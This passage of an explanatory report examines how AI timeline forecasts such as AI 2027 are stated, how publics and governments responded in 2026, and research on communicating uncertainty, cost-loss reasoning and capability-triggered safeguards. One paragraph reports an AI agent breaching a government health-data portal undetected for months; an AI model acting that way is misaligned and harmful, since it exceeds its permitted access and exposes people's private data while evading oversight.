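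The policy result deserves more weight than the result on worry, because it was consistent across the three dates and agrees with the German and American finding that urgency alone does not win support for costly measures. It is still limited, because the threat was unemployment rather than catastrophe, and participants in 2024 had much less experience of capable AI than people have now. All three versions also gave a calendar year, so nobody knows whether "in two years" would have had more effect.

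### What governments and companies did

US federal policy did not move towards stricter AI rules in the year *AI 2027* appeared. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) describes how Republican leaders tried twice in Congress to stop states from regulating AI and failed both times. President Trump then signed an executive order that told his adviser David Sacks and the head of the science policy office to propose a "minimally burdensome" national framework.

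Pressure for restraint became much more visible in the second half of 2026, and much of it came from inside the industry. On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development.

A warning about extinction spread widely in September. Fortune (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, publicly backed it. He put the chance of extinction within a decade at more than 10% and said the company had no concrete plan for controlling superintelligence. Within about two days, the Republican senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell". The left-wing senator Bernie Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development, and a former British Treasury minister called for an international treaty. According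 to Fortune, the response was more bipartisan than in four earlier episodes.

Amodei called for a slowdown the same month, and proposed legislation in a November essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. It would require risk assessments and outside testing, and let the government block risky training. A company would also have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposed a general pause. Axios reported that Sacks dismissed the plan as "regulatory capture", meaning rules that end up serving the companies they are meant to restrain.

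On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on governments to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. According to his office, he warned that AI could be near a tipping point at which it would improve itself without human direction. He gave no year, so his warning conveyed urgency without a date that could expire, but other governments could not tell from it how quickly they had to agree. The deadline comes from the diplomatic calendar, since Burnham plans to pursue the agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027.

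### How much of this was due to dates

The employees' letter and the political reaction in September came before the November forecasts, so those forecasts cannot have caused them. Earlier versions of the forecasts could have contributed, but *AI 2027* had been famous for more than a year by then, and its dates had changed only slightly in August.

The September episode suggests that the source of a warning mattered more than its date. Hubinger's warning covered ten years, a much longer period than Kokotajlo's forecasts. The new element was that safety researchers at a leading company had publicly given high odds of extinction and admitted that the company had no plan. An experienced politician may find such an admission easier to judge than a forecasting model.

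Incidents are another possible cause. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and the government did not learn of it until September. The prime minister called the incident "completely unacceptable", according to the Australian magazine Information Age, which reported in November that the country was planning tougher rules. The breach can explain this response without any forecast.

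Evidence about capabilities is the hardest influence to separate from the effect of a timeline, because a good timeline partly summarizes that evidence. METR's report led the AI Futures Project to change its dates, and Mowshowitz described Christiano's predictions as another reaction to the report. If a legislator read the report, Christiano's warning and the new forecast within the same two weeks and then supported Amodei's plan, researchers could not easily use a survey to determine which had been decisive.

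The timing may also have ordinary political causes. Leicht's *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics* advised anyone who wanted AI legislation to prepare for the period just after the November 2026 midterm elections, before the next primaries made agreement harder. Amodei published his proposals in that period.

Dates were probably a secondary factor. Short timelines made the subject urgent for specialists and shaped the details of their proposals, such as a waiting period measured in days. There is little evidence that a particular year influenced voters or governments, and Menon and Zhang's experiment gives a reason to doubt that it would.

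The forecasters assumed no substantial deliberate slowdown, so policy could still affect whether their November forecast comes true. Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project estimated that this would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, so the forecasters could not fairly blame this delay if 2027 ends without a Superhuman AI Researcher.

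## Ways to state an AI timeline and their costs

Between April 2025 and November 2026, the AI Futures Project stated its forecasts as a year in a title, a scenario, a median, a range and a full probability distribution. Newspapers mostly reported a single year. Forecasters can choose a form that still makes sense after journalists shorten it and that people can check later.

### Six forms

Suppose that at the end of 2026 a forecaster gives a 20% chance that AI will match human experts during 2027 and a 57% chance that it will do so by the end of 2030. The table shows five ways to state this forecast and a sixth form that replaces the date with a condition. The headlines are guesses based on how newspapers reported *AI 2027* and the IPCC's range of 2030–2052.

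| Form | Example | What a reader learns | Likely headline | What would count as being wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single year | "Expert-level AI in 2027" | A date, but not how probable it is | The same year | 2027 ends without it |
| Years left | "Expert-level AI within four years" | How soon, counted from the day of publication | "Four years left" | 2030 ends without it, if anyone remembers when the count began |
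| Range | "Between 2027 and 2030, with 57% probability" | Roughly how uncertain the forecaster is | "As early as 2027" | Not a single miss, since the forecaster expects one 43% of the time |
| Full distribution | "20% in 2027, 35% by the end of 2028, 57% by the end of 2030" | The chance by any date | The median or the most likely year | A poor score over many forecasts |
| Scenario | A month-by-month story set in 2027 | How it could happen and what to watch for | The year and the ending | Steps that do not happen, though few authors say how many |
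| Capability condition | "Once AI can do a month's engineering work alone, its developer must have these safeguards" | What to measure and who must act | The promise, without the threshold | The danger appears before AI reaches the threshold |

Stating a timeline as the number of years left probably makes a threat feel closest, judging by Tetik and Faro's experiments, but such a statement also goes out of date fastest.

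Headline writers can give opposite impressions of the same forecast range. Teigen (2022), in *Dimensions of uncertainty communication*, explains that a one-sided limit draws attention in one direction. For example, "more than 100 people" suggests a crowd, while "less than 200" suggests a shortfall. "As early as 2027" and "perhaps not before 2031" would both accurately describe the forecast above. Verbal expressions of uncertainty can mislead too, because people interpret them differently. In research that Teigen reviewed, people translated "not certain" into probabilities from 5% to 70%.

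Stavrova, Kleinberg and colleagues (2024), in *Expressions of uncertainty in online science communication hinder information diffusion*, found that uncertain wording makes science messages spread less online. A forecaster who puts the probability in the title, such as "A one in five chance of expert-level AI in 2027", may therefore reach fewer people, but those people will see the probability.

A scenario can show how one event leads to another, but every added step makes the whole less likely. If a scenario has ten steps and each has an 80% chance of following the last, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. Readers often think added steps make a scenario more likely. In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported that even professional forecasters rated a Soviet invasion of Poland followed by a break in US–Soviet relations as more likely than a break in relations for any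 reason.

### Whether admitting uncertainty costs trust

Experts often fear that admitting uncertainty will make them look incompetent. Van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues tested this in four online experiments and one on the BBC News website (*The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers*, 2020). In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a short text containing an estimate, such as the number of unemployed people in Britain (1,484,000). One group saw only the estimate, another also saw a range (1,413,000 to 1,555,000), and a third read that the figure could be somewhat higher or lower.

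Trust in the number averaged 4.5 on a seven-point scale for the estimate alone, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the vague statement. Across the four online experiments, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and a vague statement lowered it by 0.55. The range had almost no effect on trust in the source. Adding a range to the unemployment rate made the figure seem slightly less certain to 1,531 BBC readers but did not reduce their trust in it or in the statisticians.

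Adding only the word "estimated" to a figure did not make readers see it as less certain. In one experiment, giving a range lowered trust in the number only when the range had no central figure. "Around 2030, with a range of 2027 to 2040" may therefore be safer than "2027 to 2040".

Kerr, van der Bles and colleagues (2023), in *The effects of communicating uncertainty around statistics, on public trust*, confirmed the main result with 10,519 people in 12 countries and extended it to forecasts. In a May 2020 study, 2,309 British adults read an estimate of average daily Covid-19 deaths for either the past week or the coming one. The forecast was 591 deaths, and some participants also saw a range of 371 to 1,081. The range did not reduce trust in the forecast or its source. One reason may be that people who saw the range rated the figure no more uncertain than people who did not.

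*The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026) combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no overall effect on trust in the source. Of those studies, 23 had individually found no effect. A forecaster therefore has little reason to hide a range in order to protect trust.

Stating uncertainty can raise trust. Howe, MacInnis and colleagues (2019), in *Can acknowledging uncertainty make scientists more persuasive?*, surveyed 1,174 American adults about sea level. Those who read that it would rise about four feet, but possibly as little as one or as much as seven, trusted scientists more than those who read only the central figure. The gain disappeared when the message added that storms would carry the water further inland and cause damage nobody could predict. People may accept uncertainty more readily when it has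 limits, which would be a problem for an AI forecast that includes "or never".

The benefit of admitting uncertainty is clearest when the evidence later changes. Undark's *Uncertainty, Science, and Public Health Communication* (2024) described the concern that officials had overstated their confidence during the pandemic and lost trust as findings shifted. *When evidence changes* (Dries, McDowell and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which 800 people read a fictitious health authority's statement that a new Covid-19 vaccine was not linked to inflammation of the heart muscle. When the finding changed, the authority lost less trust if its first statement had mentioned uncertainty.

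Batteux, Bilovich and colleagues (2022), in *Negative consequences of failing to communicate uncertainties during a pandemic*, found a similar pattern for claims about how well a vaccine worked. The announcement that expressed uncertainty both gave a range and explained the uncertainty, so the experiment cannot show which of the two helped.

### What carries over to a one-off event

Much of the evidence that people can use probabilities comes from weather forecasts. In LeClerc's *Communicating Weather and Climate Uncertainty* (2014), 304 students played a road-salting game in which salting cost $1,000 and a freeze on untreated roads cost $6,000. Students who saw the probability of freezing made better decisions and trusted the forecasts more than those who saw only a temperature. This advantage disappeared among students who began with a run of inaccurate forecasts, and their trust stayed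 lower even after the forecasts improved.

The students also had 120 nights to learn what a 20% chance means. LeClerc suggested that people may cope well with weather probabilities because they can imagine many similar days. The arrival of expert-level AI is a single event and has never happened before, and earlier research had found that people have more difficulty with the probabilities of both kinds of event.

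Statisticians can calculate a range for unemployment from a survey sample, but a range for an AI timeline depends heavily on judgement. Teigen describes a principle that an estimate should be only as precise as the outcome allows, because speakers lose credibility when they make exact predictions about something nobody can calculate. "About one in five" may therefore suit an AI forecast better than "19.6%".

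An honest AI forecaster also has to admit that the method has no track record, and this admission may reduce trust more than giving a range does. According to *Effects of communicating scientific uncertainty on trust and decision making*, people trusted and used information less when they read that the evidence behind it was low-quality. They reacted similarly when they read that its quality was uncertain, and giving a reason made no difference.

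Disagreement among forecasters is another problem. In *Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion*, Gretton and Mastroianni (2025) concluded that audiences often react badly to disagreement. In one study they reviewed, conflict between researchers or findings reduced trust more than changing guidance from a single source did. Hiding disagreement could also backfire. Rode and Fischbeck argued that climate scientists may lose credibility by trying to appear unanimous about catastrophe.

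Reactions also vary within an audience. Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) expected people to trust uncertain evidence less than certain evidence when the evidence agreed with what they already believed (*The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*). If this applies to AI forecasts, people who already expect advanced AI soon may prefer a confident forecast, while sceptics may prefer a cautious one.

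The vaccine experiments probably apply best to AI timelines, because they concerned claims about a new product that later changed. But they tested only one change, and an AI forecaster may revise a date every few months. Gretton and Mastroianni knew of no research on what happens to trust when a source states uncertainty repeatedly.

### When a small probability is enough

A government does not have to decide whether 2027 or 2035 is the right date before it acts. The cost-loss rule, which meteorologists use to judge when a warning justifies a precaution, compares a probability with a ratio:

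act if probability of the loss > cost of acting / loss that acting prevents

Suppose a precaution costs $1 and prevents a loss of $20. Without it, the expected loss is $20 times the probability of the loss, which comes to $1 at a probability of 5%. The precaution is therefore justified if the chance of the loss within the planning period is above 5%, even if the median date is much later. Redwood Research's analysis similarly called even its 6% chance of powerful AI by early 2027 very concerning.

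A yes-or-no forecast adds little when a precaution costs only a small fraction of the loss it could prevent. *Probabilistic Solar Wind Forecasting Using Large Ensembles of Near‐Sun Conditions* gives an example from space weather. An imperfect yes-or-no forecast was at least as useful as long-run averages only when the precaution cost between 20% and 60% of the loss. Below 20%, always taking the precaution was better than following the forecast.

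The rule applies to the chance of a loss, whereas an AI timeline gives the chance of a capability by a given date. In the August 2026 forecast, for example, Lifland's 80% range for an Automated Coder began in June 2027, which implies a 10% chance that one arrives before then. If such a system had a 30% chance of causing the loss once it arrived, the chance of the loss would be about 3%, below the 5% threshold. If it had a 60% chance, the result would be about 6%, just above the threshold.

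The precaution may also work only partly:

threshold = cost / (loss × share of the loss prevented)

If the precaution prevents half of the loss, the threshold in the example rises from 5% to 10%. If it prevents a tenth, the threshold is 50%, and the median date becomes relevant again.

When a government starts preparing also matters. Suppose a safeguard takes two years to build and a forecast gives a 12% chance that the danger arrives in 2029. The government must start by the beginning of 2027 to be protected in time. If the danger would cause a loss of 20, starting a year later adds 2.4 to the expected loss, more than twice the cost of the safeguard. Planners need the probability for each year to calculate this, which is a good reason to publish a full distribution.

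People seldom apply the rule without help. In LeClerc's game, salting was worth its cost once the chance of freezing reached 17%. Of the 155 participants who saw a likelihood and described their strategy, only two mentioned comparing the cost with the penalty. Those who gave a cut-off put it at around 27–31% on average. When the chance was 17–23%, participants who were shown the likelihood salted less often than those who were not. A published figure of 10% could likewise reassure readers who ought to act, unless the forecaster also says what probability is high enough to justify acting.

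The rule cannot settle disagreements about the estimates it depends on. Monitoring a few AI companies would cost little, while a long pause could delay medical treatments, and nobody has good data on how much harm either would prevent. If human extinction counts as an infinite loss, every precaution against it passes the test, whatever the cost, and the rule no longer helps people choose. Costs and benefits may also fall on different people. A precaution can pass the test for the world as a whole but fail it for each country separately, as in the games with an uncertain threshold.

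### Arguments about publishing short timelines

The AI Futures Project says that superintelligence might arrive soon and that people should therefore prepare for it. The cost-loss rule supports publishing even a modest probability for this purpose. It gives less support to putting a year in a title without a probability. Warning time also helps only if someone uses it, and in Menon and Zhang's experiment, a nearer date did not increase support for any of the policies they tested.

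In May 2025, Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years, and told Axios that companies building the technology had an obligation to be honest about what was coming. But an honest forecast includes its probability, which Anthropic had left unclear in its own prediction.

Publishing a forecast also lets people hold forecasters to account. Redwood Research's analysis gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, and states that no other AI company was known to have an official date. Accountability depends on the forecast's wording, however, because a company that says only that something "could" happen can't be proven wrong.

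Critics worry that short timelines encourage a race. In *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018), Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh warned that even the rhetoric of a race could lead developers to neglect safety. Readers can also draw opposite conclusions from similar dates. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, called AGI by 2027 strikingly plausible and urged the United States to stay ahead of China. *AI 2027* instead portrayed a race as leading to extinction. The US vice-president, JD Vance, said in May 2025 that he had read *AI 2027*, but when the interviewer raised the idea of a pause, he asked what would happen if China did not pause too.

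Forecasters can reply that governments and companies already make their own predictions, so withholding their own forecasts would mainly leave the public uninformed. Nobody has shown that published timelines sped up AI development, though such an effect would be hard to detect.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected in 2025 that scenarios like *AI 2027* work as marketing for companies that want investors to believe AGI is near. A claim can help a company raise money and still be true, so his objection is a reason to examine the evidence closely rather than reject it. The objection also applies less to some forecasters than to others. When Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, he risked losing about $1.7 million in shares by refusing to sign an agreement not to criticise the company.

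Short timelines might also crowd out slower policies. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, argued that AI would transform society over decades and that governments should build resilience rather than take drastic steps against superintelligence. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested a related worry, that warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's immediate harms, in experiments with 10,800 people published in 2025. Reading about existential risk from AI made participants more concerned about it, but no less concerned about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. These results suggest that the public can worry about both, though a legislature with time for only one AI bill might still have to choose between them.

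Rode and Fischbeck's argument that failed forecasts can use up public trust also applies to AI. The best counterargument is that failing to warn can also destroy trust. *Socio-economic value of data-driven eruption forecasts* (2026) compares false alarms about volcanoes with failures to warn. Observers later judged the 1976 evacuation around La Soufrière in the Caribbean justified, although the feared eruption did not follow. Failures to warn before the eruptions of Ontake in 2014 and Whakaari in 2019 brought lasting criticism. However, people near a restless volcano can often see or feel that something is wrong, so they may forgive a false alarm more easily than readers of an AI forecast would.

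### Making a forecast easier to check

A defined milestone prevents some arguments about whether a forecast came true, but it must also measure something important. In 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by September at the latest. Redwood Research doubted that this had happened and also criticised the measure. Anthropic employees reported that AI made them only 20–40% faster, even though it probably wrote most of the code they kept at the time. Outsiders must also be able to observe the milestone. If a company automated its research with an unreleased system, the public might not find out for months.

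Regular updates show that a forecaster expects the date to change. Gretton and Mastroianni described an experiment on pandemic advice in which experts lost less credibility over changes when people had been told beforehand that changes were normal and a sign of progress. Revisions may even increase trust. In an experiment with snow forecasts, participants trusted forecasts more when the second differed from the first, perhaps because the difference alerted them to the uncertainty. But frequent updates also give journalists more dates to misreport, so each update should include the previous figure for the same milestone and statistic.

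Publishing forecasters' scores makes it harder for them to remember only their successes. The most common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one forecaster gave a 20% chance to an event in 2027 and another gave it 60%. If the event happened that year, the first would score 0.64 and the second 0.16.

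| Stated chance | Score if the event happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| 60% | 0.16 | 0.36 |

Lower scores are better, but one event is not enough to show who is the better forecaster. A scenario with many dated predictions gives more evidence, though less than the same number of independent predictions would. If AI progress is slower than expected, many of the predictions will fail for that same reason, so ten misses may come from one mistake.

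Lifland and Kokotajlo published a spreadsheet of the quantitative predictions in *AI 2027* and their outcomes, so other people can check the grading. They also compared some results with a separate forecasting survey, whose respondents expected AI to score 88% on SWE-bench Verified by the end of 2025. The actual score was 81%. The error in *AI 2027* was similar, which suggests that the benchmark was hard to predict and that the *AI 2027* forecast was not unusually careless.

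Forecasters can also publish their old dates. The AI Futures Project's history puts Kokotajlo's median date for AGI at roughly 2070 as of 2018 and 2050 as of early 2020, inferred from other probabilities he gave at the time. Readers may see the change as learning or as instability, but they can judge later revisions against this record.

It also helps to say in advance what would change the forecast. For example, a forecaster could promise to move the median at least a year later if the length of tasks AI can complete doubles only once during 2027. Without such a commitment, forecasters can easily explain away a disappointing result. In its analysis of Anthropic's prediction, Redwood Research argued that if the prediction failed, its proponents should admit this and change their views.

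### Replacing the date with a condition

Holden Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024) describes commitments that do not need a date. If a model reaches a specified capability, its developer must either have specified protections in place or delay the model. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have published safety frameworks that use capability thresholds. People who expect the capability in 2027 and people who expect it in 2040 can agree on the same rule, and it still applies if both groups are wrong.

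With a capability threshold, the difficulty is measuring whether a model has crossed it, rather than forecasting when one will. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stronger protections to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold, though it had not established that it had. Acting under this uncertainty reduces the danger of missing a threshold, but may burden a model that is still safe. The threshold games also suggest that players cooperate less when they are unsure where the threshold is. In addition, a company that sets its own threshold can change it.

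A condition must also leave enough time to respond. If a capability grows by regular doublings, work on the safeguards has to begin at

trigger level = dangerous level / 2^(time needed / doubling time)

Suppose AI becomes dangerous when it can complete tasks that take a person a year, and the safeguards take 12 months to build. If task length doubles every four months, it will double three times in that year. The developer must start building the safeguards when AI can complete tasks that take a person one-eighth of a year, or about six and a half weeks. If task length doubles every three months, the developer must start when AI can complete tasks of just over three weeks. Setting a capability trigger like this still requires a forecast, but only of progress over the next year, which people can check much sooner than a predicted date for superintelligence.

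Governments could also use several triggers instead of one. The paper on eruption forecasts suggests presenting alerts as levels of raised risk, like fire-danger ratings, because people lose trust in warnings that sound like firm predictions and repeatedly prove wrong. For AI, governments could tie each level to a measured capability and a list of precautions. Outsiders could then see why the level had changed and who now had to do what, which the Doomsday Clock doesn't show them.
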